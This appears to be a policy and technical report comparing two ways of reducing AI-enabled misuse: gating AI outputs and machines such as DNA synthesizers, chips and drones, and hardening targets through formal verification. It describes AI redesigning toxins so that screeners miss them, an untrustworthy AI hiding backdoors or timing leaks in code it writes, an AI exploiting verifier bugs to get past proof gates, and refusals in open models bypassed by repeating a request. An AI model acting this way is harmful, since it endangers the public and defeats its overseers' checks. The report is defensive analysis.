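Unlike most phone owners, a malicious owner of a synthesizer wants its secure chip to fail, and can keep the machine in a private room for as long as necessary. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to hardware running Intel's SGX extracted one of SGX's secret keys using home-made equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel doesn't claim that SGX withstands this sort of physical attack.

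The third gap is that the requester may have another machine. Synthesizers already in laboratories have no such gate, and a proof about new ones doesn't change them. Not everyone needs a synthesizer, either. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a *Science* report in which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch.

### How DNA screening works today

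Most researchers who need synthetic DNA order it from a company, and a growing number make it themselves on a benchtop synthesizer. Many companies screen their orders, which resembles an equipment gate, except that screening allows an order unless it raises a concern, while the gate blocks an action unless it comes with a proof.

Gammack, an executive of one such company, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The provider compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA. Providers also check who their customers are. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common protocol, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. A company that skips screening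 saves money and may win the orders that others turn down.

A screener refuses sequences that resemble a known danger, so it lets a completely new one through. This helps the chemist with 5,700 enzymes, but it also helps a malicious requester whose design resembles nothing in the database. Omohundro's machine would refuse a completely new sequence, because it would refuse everything that is not known to be safe.

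That weakness is becoming more important. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer looks like the original, and can help people divide a design into parts that seem harmless separately. Published tests support the first concern. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that several screening tools had failed to detect AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. Before publishing, the team worked with the tools' makers on updates that greatly improved detection, but the updated tools still missed some. The tests were done on computers, so they don't show how many of the redesigned toxins would have worked.

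Checking the customer provides information that the sequence doesn't, but it works poorly against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a US Army laboratory scientist whose job involved working with the bacterium. A later scientific review found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, the scientist would have passed almost any check on his institution and his need for the material.

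### The rules in late 2026

Governments have so far relied mainly on voluntary guidance and on conditions attached to research money.

#### United States

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces federal screening guidance back to 2010, when it was a voluntary "best practice". In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. An executive order of May 2025 then directed agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's official page on them, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

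The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. Two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, explain it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* People who receive federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
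- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework already said manufacturers of benchtop synthesis machines should build in screening as a required step before synthesis. Under the new policy, the machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is an equipment gate that relies on a screener's approval instead of a proof. Engineers could prove that a machine never starts without that approval, but not that the screener was right to give it.

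Violating the policy can end an institution's federal funding and exclude it from further funding for up to five years. That gives universities a strong reason to watch their staff, but the threat of losing funding is unlikely to deter someone planning a massacre.

The policy's main limit is that it covers only federally funded work. NTI notes that this leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals, and that a future administration can revise the policy. 王 reports that it also doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy those machines back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy because it will make misuse harder, but he worries that a malicious buyer could split an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole order. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening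 real progress but doubts that NIST has the money to carry it out quickly. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Bills in Congress would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, whoever is paying (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill early in its next term.

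#### United Kingdom and European Union

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, is for everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA and RNA in the country. The government describes the guidance as voluntary, but that may change. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering a law that would require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate.

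The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee welcomes the proposal's attention to biosafety and notes that an annex lists the technologies and synthetic sequences that would need controls (EESC, 2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, but that day agreed a position only on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. Screening in Europe remains uneven, according to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, which compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding and a mandatory rule.

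#### Buying elsewhere

A buyer refused by suppliers in one country can try another country. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are Chinese, and argues for putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about one country acting alone, because foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers. That would work for suppliers with many American customers, but a malicious buyer would look for a supplier with none.

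In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) describe what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still let a dangerous order through, so they also want policies to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which ones.

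Such secrecy conflicts with letting outsiders audit the restriction. Publishing a list of allowed sequences reveals little that could be misused, because the machine refuses everything else. The only weaknesses it could expose are sequences the board allowed by mistake. If the list were of forbidden sequences, people could learn from it which sequences to look for and which ones a request must not resemble to get past the machine.

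### Do deployed screeners come with proofs?

Nobody can prove that a screener catches every dangerous sequence, because that would require a formal definition of "dangerous". The new US policy relies on tests instead. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and have people try to get past the screeners.

Narrower proofs exist. SecureDNA, a free service for screening DNA orders, uses a cryptographic protocol to compare each order with a database of hazards without revealing the order to the service or the database to the customer. Its designers published mathematical arguments that the protocol keeps both secret, under standard cryptographic assumptions. These arguments cover only confidentiality, so they don't show that the service will detect a hazardous order.

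In 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County used formal methods to analyse how SecureDNA's computers identify themselves to one another. They found a weakness, which the developers then fixed. This work helped modestly to prevent misuse, and it did not require a theory of which sequences hurt people.

### Limits built into chips

A chip could enforce a licence much as a synthesizer enforces a list. The manufacturer or a regulator signs a message that names the chip and an expiry date, and the chip slows down or stops if it has no valid licence. A licence could also limit how many chips work together, which restricts who can train or run the largest models.

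A chip's location is another candidate. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This bound is a sound overapproximation, because slow cables can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The proof assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another computer.

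By the end of 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates the location of its chips from such delays. Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification. Both are meant mainly to stop smuggling. They could keep chips out of a hostile country, but a malicious customer who rents time on a properly licensed chip in Virginia would pass the location check.

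Tegmark and Omohundro's GPU, which would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, would restrict that customer too. It is a much harder project, because someone would have to write the specification that every permitted program must meet, with all the problems of an imposed specification, and older chips would still run anything. Controlling GPUs would also have little effect on programs that don't need one, such as most malicious software once somebody has written it.

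### Drones that refuse to fly

The simplest equipment gate for drones is geofencing, in which the drone compares its position with a map of forbidden zones and stays out of them. Engineers could prove that the control program never steers the drone into a zone as long as the position error and wind speed stay below known limits. But a false satellite signal can make the drone's measured position wrong, and people can build drones from parts that have no geofence.

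A map also doesn't show what a drone is carrying. The drones in the bioterrorism scenario could release the virus upwind of the city, from airspace where anyone may fly. Blocking that flight would require information about what was in the drone's tank.

EU law requires many new drones to alert the pilot when they are about to break an airspace restriction, but it doesn't require them to refuse, so the pilot can continue. For years, DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, went further by blocking its drones from taking off near major airports or certain government sites without special permission. In January 2025 the company replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, arguing that the operator should decide.

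## Proving the targets of attack secure

Target hardening here means using formal verification to make the systems an attacker would strike resistant to attack, whereas gates on AI outputs and on machines try to stop harm at its source. Hardening works regardless of which AI model the attacker used, if any, because a program handles the same input the same way whoever sends it.

Proving a target secure is possible only if someone can describe it mathematically, as engineers can with a hospital's file server. Nobody can prove that the hospital's patients will resist a biological virus.

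### Memory safety, step by step

A program is memory-safe if it only ever reads and writes memory that belongs to the object it means to use. Suppose an object starts at address *b* and occupies *n* bytes. Whenever the program uses that object to reach an address *a*, two conditions must hold:

- *b* ≤ *a* < *b* + *n*;
- the program has not yet given the object's memory back for other uses.

A server might let other computers check whether it is still running. The other computer sends a short text and states its length *L*, and the server sends *L* bytes back. If the text has *n* bytes, it occupies addresses *b* to *b* + *n* − 1, but the server copies everything from *b* to *b* + *L* − 1 into its reply. A computer that sends "abc" and claims a length of 60,000 gets the three letters back, followed by the next 59,997 bytes in the server's memory, whatever they contain.

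Heartbleed was essentially this flaw. In 2014, two teams independently found it in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It allowed attackers to copy secret keys without leaving a trace (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

To prove the server memory-safe, we have to show that *L* ≤ *n* whenever it starts copying. No such proof exists for the careless version, because "abc" with *L* = 60,000 is a counterexample. If the programmer adds a line that discards every message with *L* > *n*, the server copies only when *L* ≤ *n*, so every address it copies from lies inside the object. A full proof repeats this kind of argument for each memory access in the program.

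The proof assumes nothing about the message or its sender, so it also covers messages designed by future AI systems. It rules out over-reads like Heartbleed, as well as buffer overflows, in which input too long for its space overwrites adjacent memory. Overflows can be worse than over-reads because they may let attackers run their own code. Fisher and colleagues describe a song that researchers recorded to play normally on a PC but trigger an overflow in a car's CD player, which let them run code there.

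Programmers already prove memory safety on a large scale, mostly without noticing, because the compilers for languages such as Rust check most of it automatically. Google reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in such languages. The number of these flaws also fell, so their share didn't drop only because other flaws increased.

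A memory-safe server can still accept a stolen password or carry out a database command hidden in a customer's name. Stronger specifications exclude more attacks, including some that nobody thought of. Suppose the specification of an online calculator requires only that every answer be positive. If a message let an attacker run arbitrary code on the calculator, the attacker could make it answer zero. A proof that all answers are positive rules out every such message, even though the specification doesn't mention attacks. The proof doesn't rule out a message that makes the calculator reveal a secret as a positive number, so the specification would have to cover secrecy to exclude that attack.

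### The defender as an honest requester

Hardening is itself a form of proof gating in which the requester is honest. The defender asks an AI system for a program, writes the task specification, checks the proof and runs the program. As with proof-carrying code, the policy protects the party that sets it.

Letting the requester write the specification, the second premise of the argument against gating, therefore does no harm. The defender only has to describe how their own system should behave. This can still be difficult, but they have every reason to correct mistakes. Nobody has to define harm to strangers or work out what the requester wants the program for.

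The AI system that writes the program may be untrustworthy, or an attacker may have tampered with it. The main danger is that the system adds something the defender didn't ask for, such as a hidden command that unlocks the program without a password. A specification that lists only what the program must do wouldn't rule this out. Refinement is stricter because it requires the specification to allow everything the program can do. If *B*(*P*) is the set of the program's possible behaviours and *B*(*S*) is the set the specification allows, refinement means *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*S*). The hidden command is in *B*(*P*) but not in *B*(*S*), so no valid proof of refinement exists.

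The AI system could still hide something in behaviour that the specification doesn't describe. If the specification doesn't cover timing, for example, a program could leak a key by answering slightly later whenever the next bit of the key is 1.

### seL4, a kernel with a proof

The best-known example of refinement is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to the functions that need full control of the computer. Any flaw in a kernel can undermine every program that runs on it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as specified.

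The kernel is described at three levels. The abstract specification states what each system call does, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is what programmers compile. The C program has been proved to refine the executable specification, which has been proved to refine the abstract one, so the C program also refines the abstract specification.

Each refinement proof first defines when a state of the lower level matches a state of the higher one. It then shows that if two states match and the lower level takes a step, the higher level can take a step that leads to a matching state. So if the two levels match at the start, the higher level can keep matching the lower one after every step.

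The proof allows user programs to do anything to the memory they can access, so it covers all users, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no user can take it over with a buffer overflow or a malicious system call.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, but proving it correct took about 20, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof has 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that printing the proof would take about 3,500 pages.

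In their original proof, the seL4 team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and they left out the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Later work removed some of these assumptions. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team went on to prove that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel can keep separate parts of a system from influencing one another.

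Software also changes, and a proof about one version doesn't cover later ones. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report keeping the proof up to date through almost a decade of changes to the kernel. They knew of no other proof this large that anyone had maintained this way.

### Six weeks to break into a drone

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, tested whether such proofs stop real attackers. Its HACMS programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, describe the results.

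A Red Team of professional attackers first spent six weeks trying to hack the original vehicles, with full access to the source code and documentation. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They sent the quadcopter a command in flight to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter.

The researchers then rewrote the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version, which had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, was memory-safe, ignored all messages without valid authentication, and eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The Red Team got another six weeks and full access to the source code, but could not break in remotely.

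In the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One contained the verified security-critical code, including all the code for communicating with the ground station, and the other ran an unverified camera application on Linux. A separate computer handled flight control. Researchers at Boeing set up the helicopter's software similarly. The Red Team received administrator access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code it liked there, but in six weeks it neither got out of the partition nor disrupted a vehicle. When it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight, it destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

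These trials are strong evidence because they had a baseline and gave the attackers very favourable conditions. But the proofs weren't the only change. The original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary authentication alone might have prevented the hijacking. The partition test is better evidence for the proof itself, because the attackers were already inside the computer and only the kernel separated them from its security-critical code. Still, it shows only that one team failed to break through in six weeks. The trials also excluded physical and hardware attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that jamming can stop messages from reaching the quadcopter.

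### One verified compiler among eleven

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and if it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the machine code. Xavier Leroy at the French institute INRIA wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source code requires. The compiler and its proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years.

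Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If one version gave a different answer from the others, the compiler that produced it was almost certainly wrong. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

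CompCert mistranslated some programs because of six bugs in its front end, the part that reads the source code. The proof didn't cover the front end at the time. Two other bugs came from an incomplete description of the processor. But the Utah team found no mistranslations in the verified middle part, where every other compiler they tested had bugs. After Leroy's group fixed the front end, the team found no further mistranslations in the new version in about six years of computing time.

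CompCert also optimizes less than GCC or LLVM, which leaves fewer places for bugs. That can't explain the whole difference, since Csmith found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimization switched off.

### Flaws at the edge of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that come with proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers. In more than eight months of searching, they found 16 bugs:

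| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example of the effect |
|---|---:|---|
| Specification | 2 | The system could carry out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The verifier could accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Servers crashed or returned wrong data |
| Verified protocol code | 0 | |

One of the bugs in Verdi allowed a deliberate attack. A client could hide a line break and a second command inside the name of a record it requested. The server then treated one request as two and gave wrong answers to the requests that followed. The proof still held for the verified code, which had received two well-formed requests. But nobody had verified the code that turned network traffic into requests.

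The bugs in the verification tools are fewer, but they matter more for proof gates. They could make IronFleet's tools report success for an incorrect program, for instance if the operating system interrupted the verifier at the wrong moment. An untrustworthy AI that found such a bug could use it to get harmful code past the gate. A small proof checker reduces that risk, but the scripts that start the checker and read its answer need as much care as the checker itself.

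All three systems were research prototypes, so these numbers may not carry over to mature products. Fonseca and colleagues also analysed known bugs in mature unverified systems, many of which were errors in the protocols themselves. Proof therefore seems to have removed the hardest bugs and left simpler ones at the edges, where the connecting code is typically only a few hundred lines long. A testing toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for these edges detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

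#### Proofs about a design

A proof about a protocol doesn't automatically apply to the programs that implement it. Verdi uses the Raft protocol. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing software, reports violations of Raft's main safety guarantee in other implementations. Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had proved that these programs follow it.

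A design can also be insecure in a way its proof doesn't address. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on the WPA2 protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved twelve years earlier that an eavesdropper can't learn the key that a laptop and a router agree on. KRACK works without learning it:

1. The router sends the third of four set-up messages. The laptop installs the key and starts numbering its encrypted packets.
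2. The attacker blocks the laptop's reply.
3. The router gets no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The laptop installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.

The key and the packet number determine a random-looking string *k*, which the laptop combines with the packet. After the restart, two different packets *m*₁ and *m*₂ use the same *k*. An eavesdropper sees *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two strings' bits differ and 0 elsewhere. Since *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, anyone who can guess the first packet can calculate the second.

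The proof was correct, but its model left out the moment when a device installs the key. The attacker still needs to be within radio range. Manufacturers could fix the flaw by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

### Attacks that a correct proof allows

Even software with the right specification and no unverified code can leak secrets through the hardware it runs on. Spectre, an attack published in 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. A wrong guess doesn't affect the program's results, but it leaves traces in the processor's cache, and an attacker can work out secrets from them by measuring how long memory accesses take. The original seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and its model doesn't include how long an access takes. Hardware designers can fix some of these leaks, and programmers can avoid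 others, but a proof that covers them needs a much more detailed model of the processor.

Stolen credentials are a more ordinary problem. The rebuilt quadcopter ignores messages sent without valid credentials, but a thief who has them can command it. Its third guarantee, that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives, then covers the thief's messages too.

Authorized users of the target can misuse it without having to steal access. A payroll clerk may be allowed to change bank details, and a verified payroll system will carry out a fraudulent change as reliably as an honest one. Fisher and colleagues list untrustworthy users, weak passwords and side channels such as timing among the concerns for designers of secure systems, but set them all aside to concentrate on programming errors. So hardening also faces the problem of malicious authorized users, but these users have legitimate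 access to the target rather than to the AI system.

But it can limit what such a user can do. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers gave the helicopter a verified geofence that overrides its other software. In a demonstration, a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software, but the helicopter still couldn't leave its permitted area. The same worker might have been able to crash the helicopter inside that area, or cut a cable. A payroll system could similarly require two people to approve every change of bank details, which would stop a dishonest clerk acting alone but not two working together.

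### How much cheaper AI has made proofs

Cost has always been the main argument against hardening by proof. Fisher and colleagues collected figures from several projects, from which we can calculate how much proof each line of code needed:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
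| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one computer | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC, a cryptographic routine | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
| RockSalt, which checks code before a browser runs it | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

The figure of 13 person-years for seL4 probably excludes the later proofs, because it matches the effort reported in 2009, when the proof was less than half as long.

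The original seL4 proof took about 15 person-months per thousand lines of C, not counting the work on tools. At that rate, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take more than 50,000 person-years. The true figure would probably be higher, because proofs tend to get harder as programs get bigger and their parts interact. If AI did 99.9% of the work, people would still need to do 50 person-years of it.

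AI has clearly made small proofs easier to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding* reported in September 2025 that general-purpose models could write a program and its proof for 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, which partly explains its higher rate. Newer models probably do better. Most of the tasks are short exercises, though, so these rates are weak evidence of how well models would do on a kernel, where a change in one place can break proofs elsewhere.

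There is less evidence about real products. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* reports large savings, but only for distributed databases. Early in 2026 a member of the team behind Lean had Claude rewrite zlib, a compression library used almost everywhere, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Most software still uses the old version of zlib.

Kiran Gopinathan, a verification researcher, then had an AI agent test the new library with more than 100 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find an overflow in the system software that runs Lean programs and a crash in the library's unverified code for reading archives. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern nine years earlier.

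In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann treats large-scale verification as not yet achieved. She now directs a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, that has shifted funding towards verification tools and chosen cybersecurity as its first application. In her May 2026 plan, she acknowledges that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size and asks how quickly AI can change that. The amount of code that needs checking is also growing. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific toolkit on its own, a job that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

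Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review carefully. seL4's abstract specification is about a third as long as its C code. If that ratio held for a million-line system, reviewers would have to understand more than 300,000 lines of specification. AI can help explain the specification and look for surprising consequences, but someone still has to decide whether it describes the system they want.

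### Finding bugs or proving that there are none

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and then fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the time. Later that month, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

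In her reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI, Ammann argued that this kind of help doesn't favour defenders much, since attackers can use the same systems to find and exploit flaws. She thought verified software could end the contest between attackers and defenders.

Both sides can use the same tool, but the defender may get to use it first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 90 of them. If the defender runs the model before release and fixes all 90, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. This advantage depends on early access, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. It is also temporary. If next year's model can find 98 of the original 100, an attacker who runs it before the defender does will find the eight that remain. The defender has to repeat the search with each new model, while a proof remains valid until somebody changes the program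 or finds a false assumption.

Fixing flaws takes time too. A published fix shows attackers the flaw, which they can then use against anyone who hasn't updated. Some equipment is especially hard to update. After two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway in 2015, the manufacturer had to recall 1.4 million vehicles.

Ammann's claim about proof holds for a finished proof about a particular target, which helps an attacker very little. The claim is weaker for the tools that produce proofs. When a proof attempt fails, these tools can often produce a counterexample, such as the message "abc" with a claimed length of 60,000. A defender can use it to fix the bug, but an attacker who runs the tool on somebody else's unverified program can use it to start building an exploit. A ransomware gang could also use these tools on its own encryption.

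Defenders need both proof and testing. Fonseca and colleagues found their 16 bugs by testing and reading code, because the bugs lay in places the proofs didn't cover. Random testing also showed CompCert's developers which part of the compiler to verify next. An AI system that looks for flaws can concentrate on the assumptions and connecting code around a proof, which are usually much smaller than the whole program.

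The two methods also suit different software. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing programs, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. They recommend proving correct the parts that the rest of a system depends on, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography. A hospital with twenty-year-old software can have an AI system search it for flaws right away, but using proof to protect it would probably mean replacing some of that software or moving it into a partition on top of a verified kernel.

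## Gating or hardening: which prevents more misuse

Money and engineering time spent on gates can't go to hardening, so anyone trying to reduce misuse on a limited budget has to compare the two. A rough comparison needs only four fractions. The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

### Four fractions

This comparison assumes that every attack would do the same harm. A gate makes a difference only to attackers who depend on the gated system, meaning that they couldn't carry out the attack with another model or without AI. If a share *u* of attackers depend on it, and the gate stops a share *g* of those attackers, gating cuts expected harm by *u* × *g*. If a share *v* of attacks are aimed at hardened systems, and the hardening defeats a share *e* of those attacks, hardening cuts expected harm by *v* × *e*.

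Suppose *u* is 0.6, *g* is 0.5, *v* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.8. Gating then prevents 30% of the harm and hardening prevents 32%, so they are about equally effective. Now suppose that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, become as capable as the gated model, and *u* falls to 0.2. The gate still stops half of the attackers who depend on the gated model, but it now prevents only 10% of the harm, while hardening still prevents 32%.

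If the two defences work independently, an attack succeeds only by getting past both, and together they prevent 1 − (1 − *ug*)(1 − *ve*) of the harm:

| | *u* = 0.6 | *u* = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gating alone | 30% | 10% |
| Hardening alone | 32% | 32% |
| Both, if independent | 52% | 39% |

Adding a gate to hardened systems is therefore worth about 20 percentage points at first and about 7 after open models catch up.

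The effects of gating and hardening are probably not independent, though. A novice is more likely than an intelligence agency to depend on a gated model and to fail against a hardened target. In the first case, the two measures together prevent only 32% if everyone the gate stops would have failed anyway, and 62% if they stop entirely different people.

The result also depends on the assumption of equal harm. If a few skilled groups cause most of the damage, we should weight the shares by damage, and *u* will probably be lower because those groups depend least on any one company's model.

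### Attackers who choose another target

An attacker who fails may try another target. Suppose every attacker who fails makes one more attempt, at a target picked at random. A single attempt fails with probability *ve*, which is 0.32 in the example, so both attempts fail with probability 0.32². Hardening then prevents about 10% of the harm instead of 32%.

The loss is smaller if more of the targets are hardened. If *v* is 0.9, one attempt fails 72% of the time and two attempts both fail 52% of the time. Hardening a minority of targets mainly protects their owners, and it may even send attackers to the neighbours. Hardening nearly all of them protects everybody. (Attackers whom a gate refuses can switch as well, but *u* already leaves out anyone who could succeed with another model.)

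How many attackers would switch targets depends on what they want. A spy after one company's research can't get it from another company, but a ransomware gang can extort any hospital that will pay. Gangs also change methods, and some have stopped encrypting files and threatened to publish them instead. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

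### How far open-weight models lag

Of the four fractions, *u* has the best evidence, though only indirect. Several organizations measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at around three months.

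The lag in cyberattack skills matters more here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking apart a compiled program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one range, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

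AISI concludes that open models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer ranges. Barry's more recent *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind. The two organizations use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

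An average can hide weaknesses on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which tested whether Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn known flaws in Chrome into working exploits. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels. CAISI had likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

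A test from November suggests the opposite. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, the evaluation company Vals had several models break into two simulated corporate environments. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one organization's network into another's, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. Two scenarios are weak evidence of the size of the performance gap, but the test suggests that price won't keep attackers from switching to an open model.

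The safeguards in open models will not prevent deliberate misuse. Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits and run offensive operations without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. Someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

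### What a few months' delay is worth

With a lag of six months, *u* depends on the attack. If an older open model is good enough, nobody has to go through a gate, and *u* is close to zero. If the attack requires a capability that only the newest models have and the attackers lack, *u* is close to one until an open model catches up. A gate on the best closed models therefore delays most misuse rather than preventing it permanently.

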